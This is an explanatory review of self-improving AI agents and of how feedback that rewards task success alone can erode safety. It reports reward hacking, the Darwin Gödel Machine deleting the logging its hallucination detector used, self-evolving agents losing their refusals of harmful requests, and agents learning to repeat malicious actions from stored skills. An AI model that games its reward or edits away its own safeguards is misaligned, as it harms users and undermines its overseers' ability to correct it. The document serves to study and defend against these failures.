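# Rewarding Robustness Together with Task Success in Self-Improving Agents

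## How feedback shapes a self-improving agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. At each step the model receives text that describes the situation and produces text that names an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The system performs the action and returns the result, and this goes on until the model stops or hits a limit. The model itself only turns text into text. Everything else that makes it an agent is the harness: the prompts, tools, memory, control code and checks around the model. (Some authors say "scaffold" for the same thing.)

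Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide a harness into four parts. The first assembles what the model reads at each step and trims old material. The second, a control part, sets step limits, breaks repetitive loops and hands subtasks to other agents. The third, an action interface, turns the model's text into real commands and formats what comes back. The fourth runs tests when the model signals that it has finished, and sends failures back for repair. Shah and Kathrotia cite evaluations of one model in different production harnesses, where the way it failed depended on the harness's design and the cost per solved task varied by up to a factor of ten.

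Most agents change only when an engineer changes them, but a self-improving agent's own experience changes its weights (the model's numerical parameters), prompts, memory, tools or code, and therefore its later behaviour. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) sets three conditions: the update must come from experience, it must have a lasting effect on behaviour, and the system must do some exploring or learning on its own initiative. An agent that remembers the start of a conversation only until the conversation ends therefore does not qualify. The survey describes full autonomy as an aspiration for now and also includes partly automated systems.

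### The improvement loop

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) built a simulated service in which an agent handles an operations team's tickets asking it to clear stale cache entries, which are temporary copies of data that have gone out of date. As a trap, the notes in some tickets suggest a wildcard command or administrator rights that would also delete an entry still in use.

How would this agent improve itself? Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, separate the steps in a way that is useful for everything that follows. Write Aₜ for the agent at round t, meaning its weights, memory, tools and workflow taken together. Slightly simplified, one round goes like this:

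1. Run. Given a goal g, the agent Aₜ acts and leaves a trace τ, the record of what it did. The model's choices are partly random, so two runs of the same ticket can leave different traces.
2. Collect feedback. An evaluator F looks at the trace and at the environment E before and after the run, and returns a feedback signal: f = F(τ, g, E). Here F might be a script that checks whether the stale entries are gone. It could also be a set of rules, a second model or a person.
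3. Propose. A proposal mechanism P turns trace and feedback into a set of candidate changes: Δ = P(Aₜ, τ, f). One candidate might be a note that recommends the wildcard because it is quick.
4. Select. A selection rule picks one candidate δ from Δ, or none. It has two inputs, an estimate û of how useful each candidate is and a condition c, which stands for the evidence that the change is safe and authorised.
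5. Commit. The system writes the change into the agent: Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δ). The next round starts from there.

The split between û and c matters most. If the script only checks for stale entries, deleting a live entry does not change f, and the wildcard note will get a high û. Only c can then stop the note from becoming permanent, and c covers only the requirements that someone thought to include. Chen and colleagues write that a locally successful update has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". They offer this as one way an agent could drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

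In practice, c can be lenient. The system in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) reviews each new rule twice against the written policy and blocks it only if both reviews report a violation. A review that returns no valid reply never blocks a rule.

### Three places where the signal acts

The loop can change the model's weights, the text and code of the harness, or a store of memories and skills. Feedback works somewhat differently in each case.

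The usual method for updating weights is reinforcement learning. The system tries many courses of action, scores them with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. The classic examples are the chess and Go programs that David Silver and colleagues built in 2017, which learned by playing against themselves, with the result of the game as the reward. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, count these programs among the forerunners of today's self-improving agents. Language-model agents can learn the same way, with the reward based on passing a test instead of winning a game. Proposing, selecting and committing a change then happen in a single numerical update, so nobody gets a readable edit to approve or refuse. The reward therefore has to capture everything the designers want. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026),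 in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe weight updates as slow and expensive but stable, and harness updates as faster and easier to undo.

Edits to the harness are separate, readable changes, so a system can test each one before keeping it. The acceptance gate is the rule the system uses to compare the agent before and after a change and decide whether to keep the change.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known agent that edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite helps. Real systems cannot produce such proofs, so the Darwin version runs tests instead. It begins with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.

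- The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Better scores raise an agent's chance and existing offspring lower it, but every agent keeps some chance.
- The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature for itself, and then writes that feature into its own code as an ordinary programming task.
- The new agent takes a first test of 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code it goes on to 50 more, and on the benchmark SWE-bench (bug reports from real software projects) the strongest candidates go on to 200 in all.
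- The new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the system discards it.

The gate is permissive. A child that scores worse than its parent still gets in, and the benchmark score matters later, when parents are chosen. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because a drop in score can precede an improvement. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent included two such drops. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added features such as an editing tool that shows and replaces selected lines, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose between them. The gain carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search.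 With that model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agents had no control over the archive or the rule for picking parents at any point.

Other systems are stricter about which changes they keep. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model edits its own harness and keeps an edit only if it improves results on the training tasks without worsening them on a separate validation set. With GLM-5, these edits raised the score from 46.1% to 57.0%. Among other things, they made the agent produce required files earlier. The validation check matters because, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, an agent that improves on tasks it used to fail may no longer solve the ones it used to pass.

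The third place where feedback acts is the agent's memories and skills, where a skill is a stored procedure that the agent can reuse. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives an exact rule for keeping them. When the evaluator accepts a revised answer, a model summarizes the revision as one short procedure and removes everything specific to the task. The procedure describes a trigger in at most 10 words and the action to take in at most 14. The store holds 12 procedures, and when it overflows, the one with the weakest record of accepted uses is removed. The agent sees at most two procedures for each new draft, and that record helps to determine which two. Feedback therefore affects which procedures are stored, retrieved and removed. A procedure that prevents a rare accident would presumably do badly under such a rule, since it seldom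 gets the chance to build up a record.

Checks on memory can also be lighter than checks on code. In *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a system for writing low-level programs for Ascend AI chips, the agent adds notes directly to a shared knowledge base and marks them as awaiting human review. To change the code, it has to open a request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. But a note recommending a wildcard can do as much harm as a line of code that runs one. Other designs also test remembered rules. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes its own behavioural rules, but the runtime keeps only those that pass an evidence test.

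### Task success and robustness

Task success means that the agent reached the task's stated goal, usually as judged by a test or the final state of the environment. For the cache ticket, success means that the stale entries are gone.

System-level robustness is how well the whole agent, model and harness together, keeps working within its limits across repeated runs, altered inputs, tool faults, attacks and later changes to itself. It has six parts, and the cache ticket can illustrate each:

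- Consistency: the agent clears the right entries on the tenth run of the ticket as well as on the first.
- Tolerance of changed inputs: a reworded ticket, or a different naming scheme for the entries, does not throw it off.
- Tolerance of tool faults: if the delete command times out halfway, the agent checks what is already gone before it tries again.
- Security: if an outsider has planted an instruction in the ticket to use administrator rights, the agent does not follow it.
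- Limited side effects: the entry in use is still there afterwards.
- Preservation of safeguards: the rule that makes the agent ask an owner before deleting anything still exists, and still works, after the agent has rewritten its own instructions.

A safeguard is a rule, check or permission limit in the harness that prevents a particular harm. *SHE* (2026), a system that evolves safety harnesses, stores safeguards as a text contract in the prompt, as rule records, as remembered pairs of harmful and harmless cases, and as policies on tool calls. In many self-improving agents, the loop can edit or delete safeguards like any other text. Safety also depends on the model. In tests by So and colleagues, a harness that kept harm very low under one model let a great deal through under a weaker one, which is why the definition covers model and harness together.

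An agent that uses the wildcard completes the ticket and passes the test, but it also deletes the entry in use. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a similar result from 32 runs of a single task that involved a change request. All 32 runs passed the task's own check, but the agent did damage in 4 of them. With so few runs, the true rate of damage could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 29%, but anyone testing only for success would have recorded no damage. On another task, the agent failed the check in 6 of 16 runs with no damage observed, so neither measure can replace the other. Some faults are even harder to notice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a fact deleted from an agent's memory can survive in a summary or cache and keep influencing answers while the tasks themselves succeed.

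Zhang and colleagues raise the same worry about their own system, writing that the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the benchmarks leave out safety and robustness. They had some reason to worry, because in a side experiment the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of the true reward, which reflects what people want, and J₂(π) for the expected total of the proxy, which is what the system measures. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such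 that

J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. The proxy is unhackable only if no such pair exists.

Invented numbers for the cache agent illustrate the condition. Under a careful policy, the agent asks owners first, closes 90 of 100 tickets and deletes nothing in use. Under a hasty policy, it closes 98 but deletes a live entry on 10 of them. The hasty policy scores higher if only closed tickets count. But if deleting a live entry does as much harm as closing five tickets does good, the hasty policy's total falls to 48, while the careful policy's stays at 90.

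Whether a proxy that leaves out details is safe depends on whether those details can together outweigh something it does reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more. A proxy can also leave out differences in value between rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that treats them as equal is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms scores higher than cleaning the last one but is worth only 2.5.

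The robot has only a few fixed choices. Once policies may be random, the conditions for unhackability become much stricter. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is short if an agent may pick a policy at random at the start and then keep to it. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither reward gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both, and mixing the two in different proportions produces every level of reward in between. Any third policy matches one mixture on true reward and one on proxy reward. If those mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, which is a hack. The two mixtures must therefore always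 be the same, so both measures rank all policies alike. A longer proof covers policies that depend only on the current state.

Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies. In a later summary, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that this helps much in practice, because such proxies are essentially tiny adjustments of the true reward.

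A score that rewards robustness along with task success is still a proxy. Adding a penalty for deleted entries closes one gap, but unless the score perfectly matches the true objective, an agent could still raise its score while doing worse on that objective. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable score is far from guaranteed to be hacked, since a search may never find a policy that exploits it.

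Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the condition clearly too restrictive and propose another. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Hacking then means that the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition as an inequality, which in the notation above is J₁(π*) < J₁(π₀), where π* is the policy that maximises the proxy and π₀ is the reference. For a self-improving agent, the obvious reference is the agent as it was before the loop began. By this definition, the cache agent has hacked its score if, counting the lost entries, it ends up serving the operations team worse than the version they first installed.

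## Why feedback usually rewards task success alone

The script that scores the cache agent checks for stale entries but not live ones. Whoever wrote it probably never decided that live entries do not matter. Several ordinary causes push evaluators towards rewarding task success, and would do so even if everyone involved cared about robustness.

### Cheap checks, rare failures and single scores

Feedback often rewards task success alone partly because success is easier to check than harm. A script can check whether the stale entries are gone, and unit tests can check a piece of code in seconds. Judging harm is usually harder. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the skills that agents save from past tasks, using one language model to decide whether a run had done harm and another to rate how unsafe each saved skill was. To check such judgements, three people labelled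 450 runs and about 100 skills. A third model agreed with the human majority on 93.56% of the runs, about as often as two people agreed with each other. So model judges can be good enough, but someone has to write their instructions, pay for them and check them. Some harm checks are easy to automate. For example, a script could list the live cache entries before and after each run, but only if someone had thought of that particular accident beforehand.

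Serious failures are also rare. Suppose the cache agent deletes a live entry once in 200 runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests most of its new agents on 60 tasks, and a trial of that length would show no deletions about three times in four. A longer trial would be more likely to catch the problem, but the loop would have to run one for every proposed change.

Many weaknesses appear only under conditions that a benchmark never creates. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes itself a tool for unpacking archives. The tool may work on every ordinary archive and still be dangerous, because an attacker can build an archive whose file paths lead outside the target folder. Other weaknesses appear only in a second task, so a benchmark that starts every task afresh cannot catch them. For *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built a personal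 assistant's workspace from 89 linked data files so that the same records could be relevant in different settings. An agent may rightly combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record to prepare for a medical appointment, and then wrongly do the same when an employer asks for something.

The way results are published also favors task success. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. They count public leaderboards among the ways benchmarks put pressure on developers. They also compared ten models and found no safety protocol covering several dimensions that developers applied consistently to all ten. A developer who wanted to compete on robustness would therefore have no agreed scale for doing so. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and robustness separately.

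Mao and colleagues' results show how much a ranking by task success can hide. With the coding agent Codex, two methods of learning skills completed more than 79% of the harmless tasks, which would put them at the top of such a ranking. The same agents did harm on more than 64% of the malicious tasks. (Codex did about as badly without learning any skills, so the ranking would have hidden an old problem in this case.)

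### What a finite evaluation leaves out

More money and better benchmarks would ease all of these problems, but the remaining cause is harder to remove. Ulurmak and Kurban briefly note that when an evaluation omits important qualities, optimisation can favour the measured ones. They take the idea from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which adapts a classic economics result from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer can measure some parts of a job more easily than others, and if pay depends on the measurable parts, workers shift their effort towards them. For instance, a call-centre worker paid per call has a reason to hurry callers off the line, even without bad intentions.

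Wang and Huang describe the result of a task by N qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K. The designers value quality i at wᵢ, and the score rewards a covered quality at rᵢ. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, which in practice means computation, and effort on any quality brings diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, with the rest coming from the designers' aims that the agent has absorbed. The agent then acts as if its weights were

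- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered quality, and
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an omitted one.

The agent divides its budget so that one more unit of effort would bring the same weighted return on every quality. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never gives an omitted quality more effort than the designers would, and that the total value to the designers falls. In their proof, leaving a quality out lowers its weight relative to every covered quality. If the agent still gave the omitted quality more effort than the designers would, equal returns would require more effort on every other quality too, and the total would exceed the fixed budget.

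In an invented example, the cache agent has 100 units of effort to divide between clearing entries and checking with their owners. The designers give each task a weight of 1, while the score gives clearing a weight of 1 and checking none. The quality of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designers would want 50 units on each, for a total value to them of 14.1. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 on clearing and 20 on checking, and the value drops to 13.4. At λ = 0.8, where the score influences the agent more strongly, the split is about 96 to 4 and the value is 11.8.

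Tools make matters worse, on this account. Each tool adds at least one quality (does the agent use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, and a share α of pairs interacting,

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2.

If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate, and 20 tools create at least 210. As the number of tools grows, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers therefore tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number. A self-improving agent that writes its own tools could add more overnight without anybody adding a test.

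A judge could look at the whole run and give it one overall score. Wang and Huang argue that a single score supplies only one dimension of feedback and so controls almost nothing. This seems too strong, because the agent in their own model already adds up the rewards for all covered qualities into one number. A single score that weighted every quality exactly as the designers do would cause no distortion. The effect of a score depends on which qualities change it and by how much, so their argument does not rule out combining success and robustness in one score.

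The account is also purely theoretical so far. Wang and Huang propose testing it by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether its unmeasured qualities get worse, but they report no experiments. Ulurmak and Kurban call the account a related intuition and decline to assume that training on a reward and selecting by benchmark score are mathematically equivalent. That caution matters for agents that edit their own harness, because the loop picks among edits, and the theorem applies only if the outcome looks as though an agent had divided its effort in this way. It plausibly would in some cases, since an edit that drops the owner check saves steps without lowering the score.

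### How often feedback rewards robustness

Reviews of the field mostly support the claim that robustness is rarely rewarded. Shao and colleagues say that earlier work on self-evolving agents shares a focus on improving capability, and in their formal description the utility that such an agent maximises is typically a function of its performance. Das and colleagues likewise write that much of the literature treats self-improvement as acquiring capability, often within a single domain. Neither group gives a count. Chen and colleagues, whose survey draws on 683 papers, find plenty of work on admitting, retrieving and containing unsafe material in an agent's stored state, but little evidence on what happens once the agent resumes adapting. Their finding is more about what researchers study than what systems reward, but it is consistent with the claim.

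There are exceptions. SHE evolves safety harnesses, so safety is the whole purpose of its loop. Self-Harness rejects edits that worsen results on a validation set, which protects consistency though not much else. Mao and colleagues' own system, SafeEvolve, goes further:

- When the agent writes a skill, a critic model gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages, which a second component can delete or narrow.
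- When a later task calls for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk.
- Whenever a run does harm, the system counts it against every skill that the agent had retrieved, and it retires a skill once the evidence against it passes a threshold.

In tests on the agent OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods, SafeEvolve cut the harm rate in later harmless tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced completion of those tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that first tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks had a completion rate of 52.0% and a harm rate of 5.3%.

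Developers can also judge robustness outside the loop, when they decide whether to release a model. For example, a developer might shelve a new model that does very well on its tasks but does not reliably stay within its set scope in internal tests. This makes staying within scope a requirement for release, however well the model performs its tasks. But the decision comes after training and does not change the training reward.

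### What success-only improvement costs

Harm done by an improved agent is a cost of improvement only if the agent would have behaved better without it. The published figures often mix the two cases. Shao and colleagues looked for harm along four routes:

- Model. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were all less safe on tests with harmful requests after this training, and so was a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters that had trained on planning tasks in environments generated by the AgentGen method. When Shao and colleagues tested two of the smaller models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually. A computer-use agent, SEAgent, lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites.
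- Memory. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on SWE-bench tasks and distilled strategies from them. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.
- Tools. In 25 test cases, an agent built a tool for a harmless task and then met a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, it acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. Sometimes the tool itself was vulnerable, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.
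- Workflow. AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organise model calls, ran for 20 rounds on programming problems with Qwen2.5-72B. Refusals of harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow made three attempts and selected among them, which tended to favour the more detailed and more harmful answer.

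The memory result is the clearest case of lost safety, because the agent refused nearly all harmful requests before it started learning. The workflow result is mixed, since the original agent already complied with more than half of them. For the tool cases, Shao and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that had not built its own tools, so the 65.5% may well reflect models that write insecure code even without self-improvement.

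The same goes for a second tool experiment, in which agents had to spot malicious code hidden in popular GitHub projects. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of 371 samples, but it refused 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess safety first. The model was evidently capable of much of the caution it failed to show by default, and no improvement process had removed that caution.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues traced a failure to a particular piece of feedback. They simulated a customer-service agent that remembered past cases and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. In a related test with 40 cases and seven models, no model acted unsafely without memories, but with them even leading models mostly chose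 whatever had scored well before over what served the user or the business. The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the test shows what misleading memories can do but provides little evidence of how often agents would collect them.

Das and colleagues designed SEABench to measure lost safety more directly. Each of its 48 sequences contains five tasks from which the agent may learn, followed by five that test its safety. The agent can change its instructions, memory handling or tools. It sees how well it completed each task but never sees its safety score. A second agent with the same model does the same work without changing itself. Das and colleagues ran 720 safety tests across three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The improving agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks and the unchanging ones 35.7%. The improving agents also failed on safety in 316 tests, or 43.9%,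 while the unchanging ones never did.

The zero must be read in light of how the cases were selected. An automated search rewrote the test tasks to find versions on which the improving agent failed and the unchanging one did not. The 316 failures therefore prove that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A better comparison covers all 3,435 task versions that the search tried. The improving agents failed on 1,105 of them (32.2%) and the unchanging agents on 833 (24.3%). Both failed on 591 versions, only the improving agent on 514, and only the unchanging agent on 242. So the unchanging agents shared more than half of the improving agents' failures, and improvement added a net 8 percentage points to the failure rate. Even this comparison is biased towards finding harm, because the search was designed to find it. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the runs, including its own.

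In the final tests, agents that had changed their tools failed most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for changed instructions and 37.1% for changed memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when the user asked, when hiding them should have stayed the default. A mistake like that takes effect every time the tool runs, and the agent's reasoning may look harmless.

SEABench involves no attacker, but Mao and colleagues studied what happens when some of the practice tasks are malicious. They ran four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all on the model MiniMax-M2.7, through 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three related harmless ones, and the agent could save skills after each block. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session that kept only the saved skills. In one example, a user has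 the agent install a Git hook (a script that runs automatically on certain actions in a code project) that sends private settings to an outside address, and save this as the standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the malicious hook again.

The four agents already did most of the harm on the malicious tasks without saving any skills, at rates of 43.6% to 65.3%. Skill learning raised the rate in 17 of 21 combinations of agent and method, in the worst case from 43.6% to 83.6%. In the new session, by contrast, agents without saved skills did almost no harm. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19, and did harm there in 15, on up to 30.7% of tasks.

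When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious practice with harmless practice, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Most of the harm therefore came from learning to repeat bad requests that had succeeded. But harmless practice was not always safe. In a separate experiment with two of the combinations, the harm rate averaged 16.0% before any malicious task and 35.3% after only three.

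None of these experiments compares the same loop under feedback on success alone and under feedback on both success and safety. SEABench comes close, since its agents saw only completion scores, but it has no group that also saw safety scores. The results show that improvement can erode safety when the feedback doesn't measure it. They don't show how much of this erosion better feedback would prevent, though SafeEvolve's results suggest it could prevent a lot.

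### Robustness as a by-product

Perhaps a separate reward for robustness is unnecessary, because more capable agents become more robust anyway. An agent that checks what a timed-out command has already done will finish more tickets than one that starts again without checking, so a score for finished tickets already rewards tolerance of tool faults. It rewards consistency in the same way. In Wang and Huang's model, an omitted quality also improves if it depends partly on the same effort as a covered one, which reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it.

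Some of the results fit this. Mao and colleagues tested a version of SafeEvolve that kept its controls but received only signals of usefulness. On OpenClaw, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 8.0% and raised task completion from 53.3% to 72.0%. Removing skills that worked poorly evidently removed some dangerous ones too. Learning skills lowered harm on malicious tasks in four of the 21 combinations, with the largest drop, from 65.3% to 56.4%, for Codex with the SkillOpt method. SkillOpt also caused no harm in the new session with any of the four agents. On SEABench, the improving agent safely handled 242 task versions that the unchanging one did not, although chance differences between runs must account for some of them.

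However, the safety gained as a by-product is limited. The version given feedback only on usefulness still retrieved unsafe skills on 30.7% of tasks in the new session, only slightly below the 35.3% without any controls, and it caused twice as much harm as the full SafeEvolve. General ability does not reliably predict safety either. In Shao and colleagues' memory test, GPT-5 was the safest of the seven models and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least safe, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in the test where agents built their own tools.

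The view is probably closest to right for consistency and fault tolerance, which these three studies hardly measured. It is weakest where care takes extra effort without improving task success. The cache agent's score doesn't improve when it asks an owner before deleting an entry, for example, and a more capable agent may just get better at finding the wildcard.

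## Choosing and measuring robustness properties

An agent can succeed at its tasks without being robust, so developers have to decide which robustness properties matter for the agent's job and how to measure each one. Deleting a stale cache entry twice usually does no harm, so an agent that manages a cache can repeat a delete command that may or may not have worked. An agent that repeats a payment after a timeout could send the money twice, so its developers have much more reason to test how it handles timeouts.

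Robustness measurements also go out of date as the agent changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and their supervisors, proposes that a reliability claim should hold only for a stated degree of autonomy, setting, list of permitted and forbidden actions, and set of controls. Under this proposal, a change to the model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour would normally void the claim, and a self-improving agent makes such changes continually.

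### Repeated runs

The obvious test of consistency is to give the agent the same task several times. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests, introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a test can identify the attempt that works. It is less suitable for customer service, because an airline customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by other runs that would have succeeded.

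If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula considers every group of k runs that one could pick from the n and gives the share of groups in which all the runs succeeded.

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and take k = 8. There are 45 ways to pick 8 runs from 10, and only one of them picks exactly the eight successes, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. But an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time has a 0.8⁸ = 16.8% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The two figures differ so much because ten runs say very little about eight in a row. With a true success rate of 80%, the estimate from ten runs would be

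- 0% about 32% of the time (seven successes or fewer),
- 2.2% about 30% of the time (eight successes),
- 20% about 27% of the time (nine successes), and
- 100% about 11% of the time (ten successes).

These average 16.8%, which is what "unbiased" means, but no single result is close to it. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives less erratic results, but they are too high on average (28.7% here). More runs, more tasks or a smaller k all help. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an exact formula for the sampling variance of the pass@k estimate, and swapping successes and failures turns it into one for pass^k. However, the formula needs the true success rate, which an evaluator can only estimate.

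Two agents with the same mean success rate can also differ sharply in pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds on every task with probability 0.8, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds with probability 0.6 on the rest. Both have a mean success rate of 80%, but at k = 8 the first scores 16.8% and the second about 51%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always completes. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the mean success rate to separate consistency from ability. The benchmark uses k = 3, but at k = 8 this ratio would be 21% for the first agent and 64% for the second.

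Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency and much else on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. (The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.) The model ran each task five times, and further runs added reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats. From all this they computed 12 metrics in four groups:

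- consistency of outcomes, of the actions taken and of the resources used;
- robustness to faults, format changes and rewording;
- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often and how badly it breaks set rules.

Over those two years, reliability improved far less than accuracy. The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, so when a recent model reports 80% confidence, it is more likely to be right about 80% of the time. But consistency of outcomes stayed low for all the models. Repeated runs tended to contain the same kinds of action in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. They used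 only one harness per benchmark, so the results could differ with another harness.

To measure outcome consistency, they take each task's success rate p over the five runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. The result is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and lower if outcomes vary within a task. An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect score. This is deliberate, because the measure is supposed to be independent of accuracy, but it makes the measure unsuitable as a reward by itself. Also, with only five runs, an agent whose success was a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0.

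Ten runs take about ten times the resources of one, and they measure only the property being checked. For example, an agent that used the wildcard command on every ticket would get a perfect score for consistency.

### Reworded instructions and other changed inputs

Evaluators test tolerance of changed inputs by rewording a task without changing its meaning and checking whether the result changes. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. Many models did worse on the paraphrases, and models differed much more in this than in their response to technical faults. The ratio probably understates the problem because it compares totals. An agent that fails ten tasks it had solved in the original wording, but solves ten others it had failed, still scores 1.

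*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines rewording, faults and repetition. It covers 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were each tested as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reflects on its failures. Each configuration ran twice, for a total of 1,280 runs. Light rewording changed synonyms, date formats and the order of requirements. Medium rewording added irrelevant details, corrections halfway through and full paraphrases. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.88%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.12%) with medium rewording. GPT-4o did about equally well at 82 times the cost.

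Gupta also claims that a single-run success rate overestimates reliability by 20–40%, but the reported results don't show a gap that large. Even medium rewording and tool faults together lowered the rate only to 84.0%. The models are now old and the tasks are few, so the study's design is probably more useful than its exact figures.

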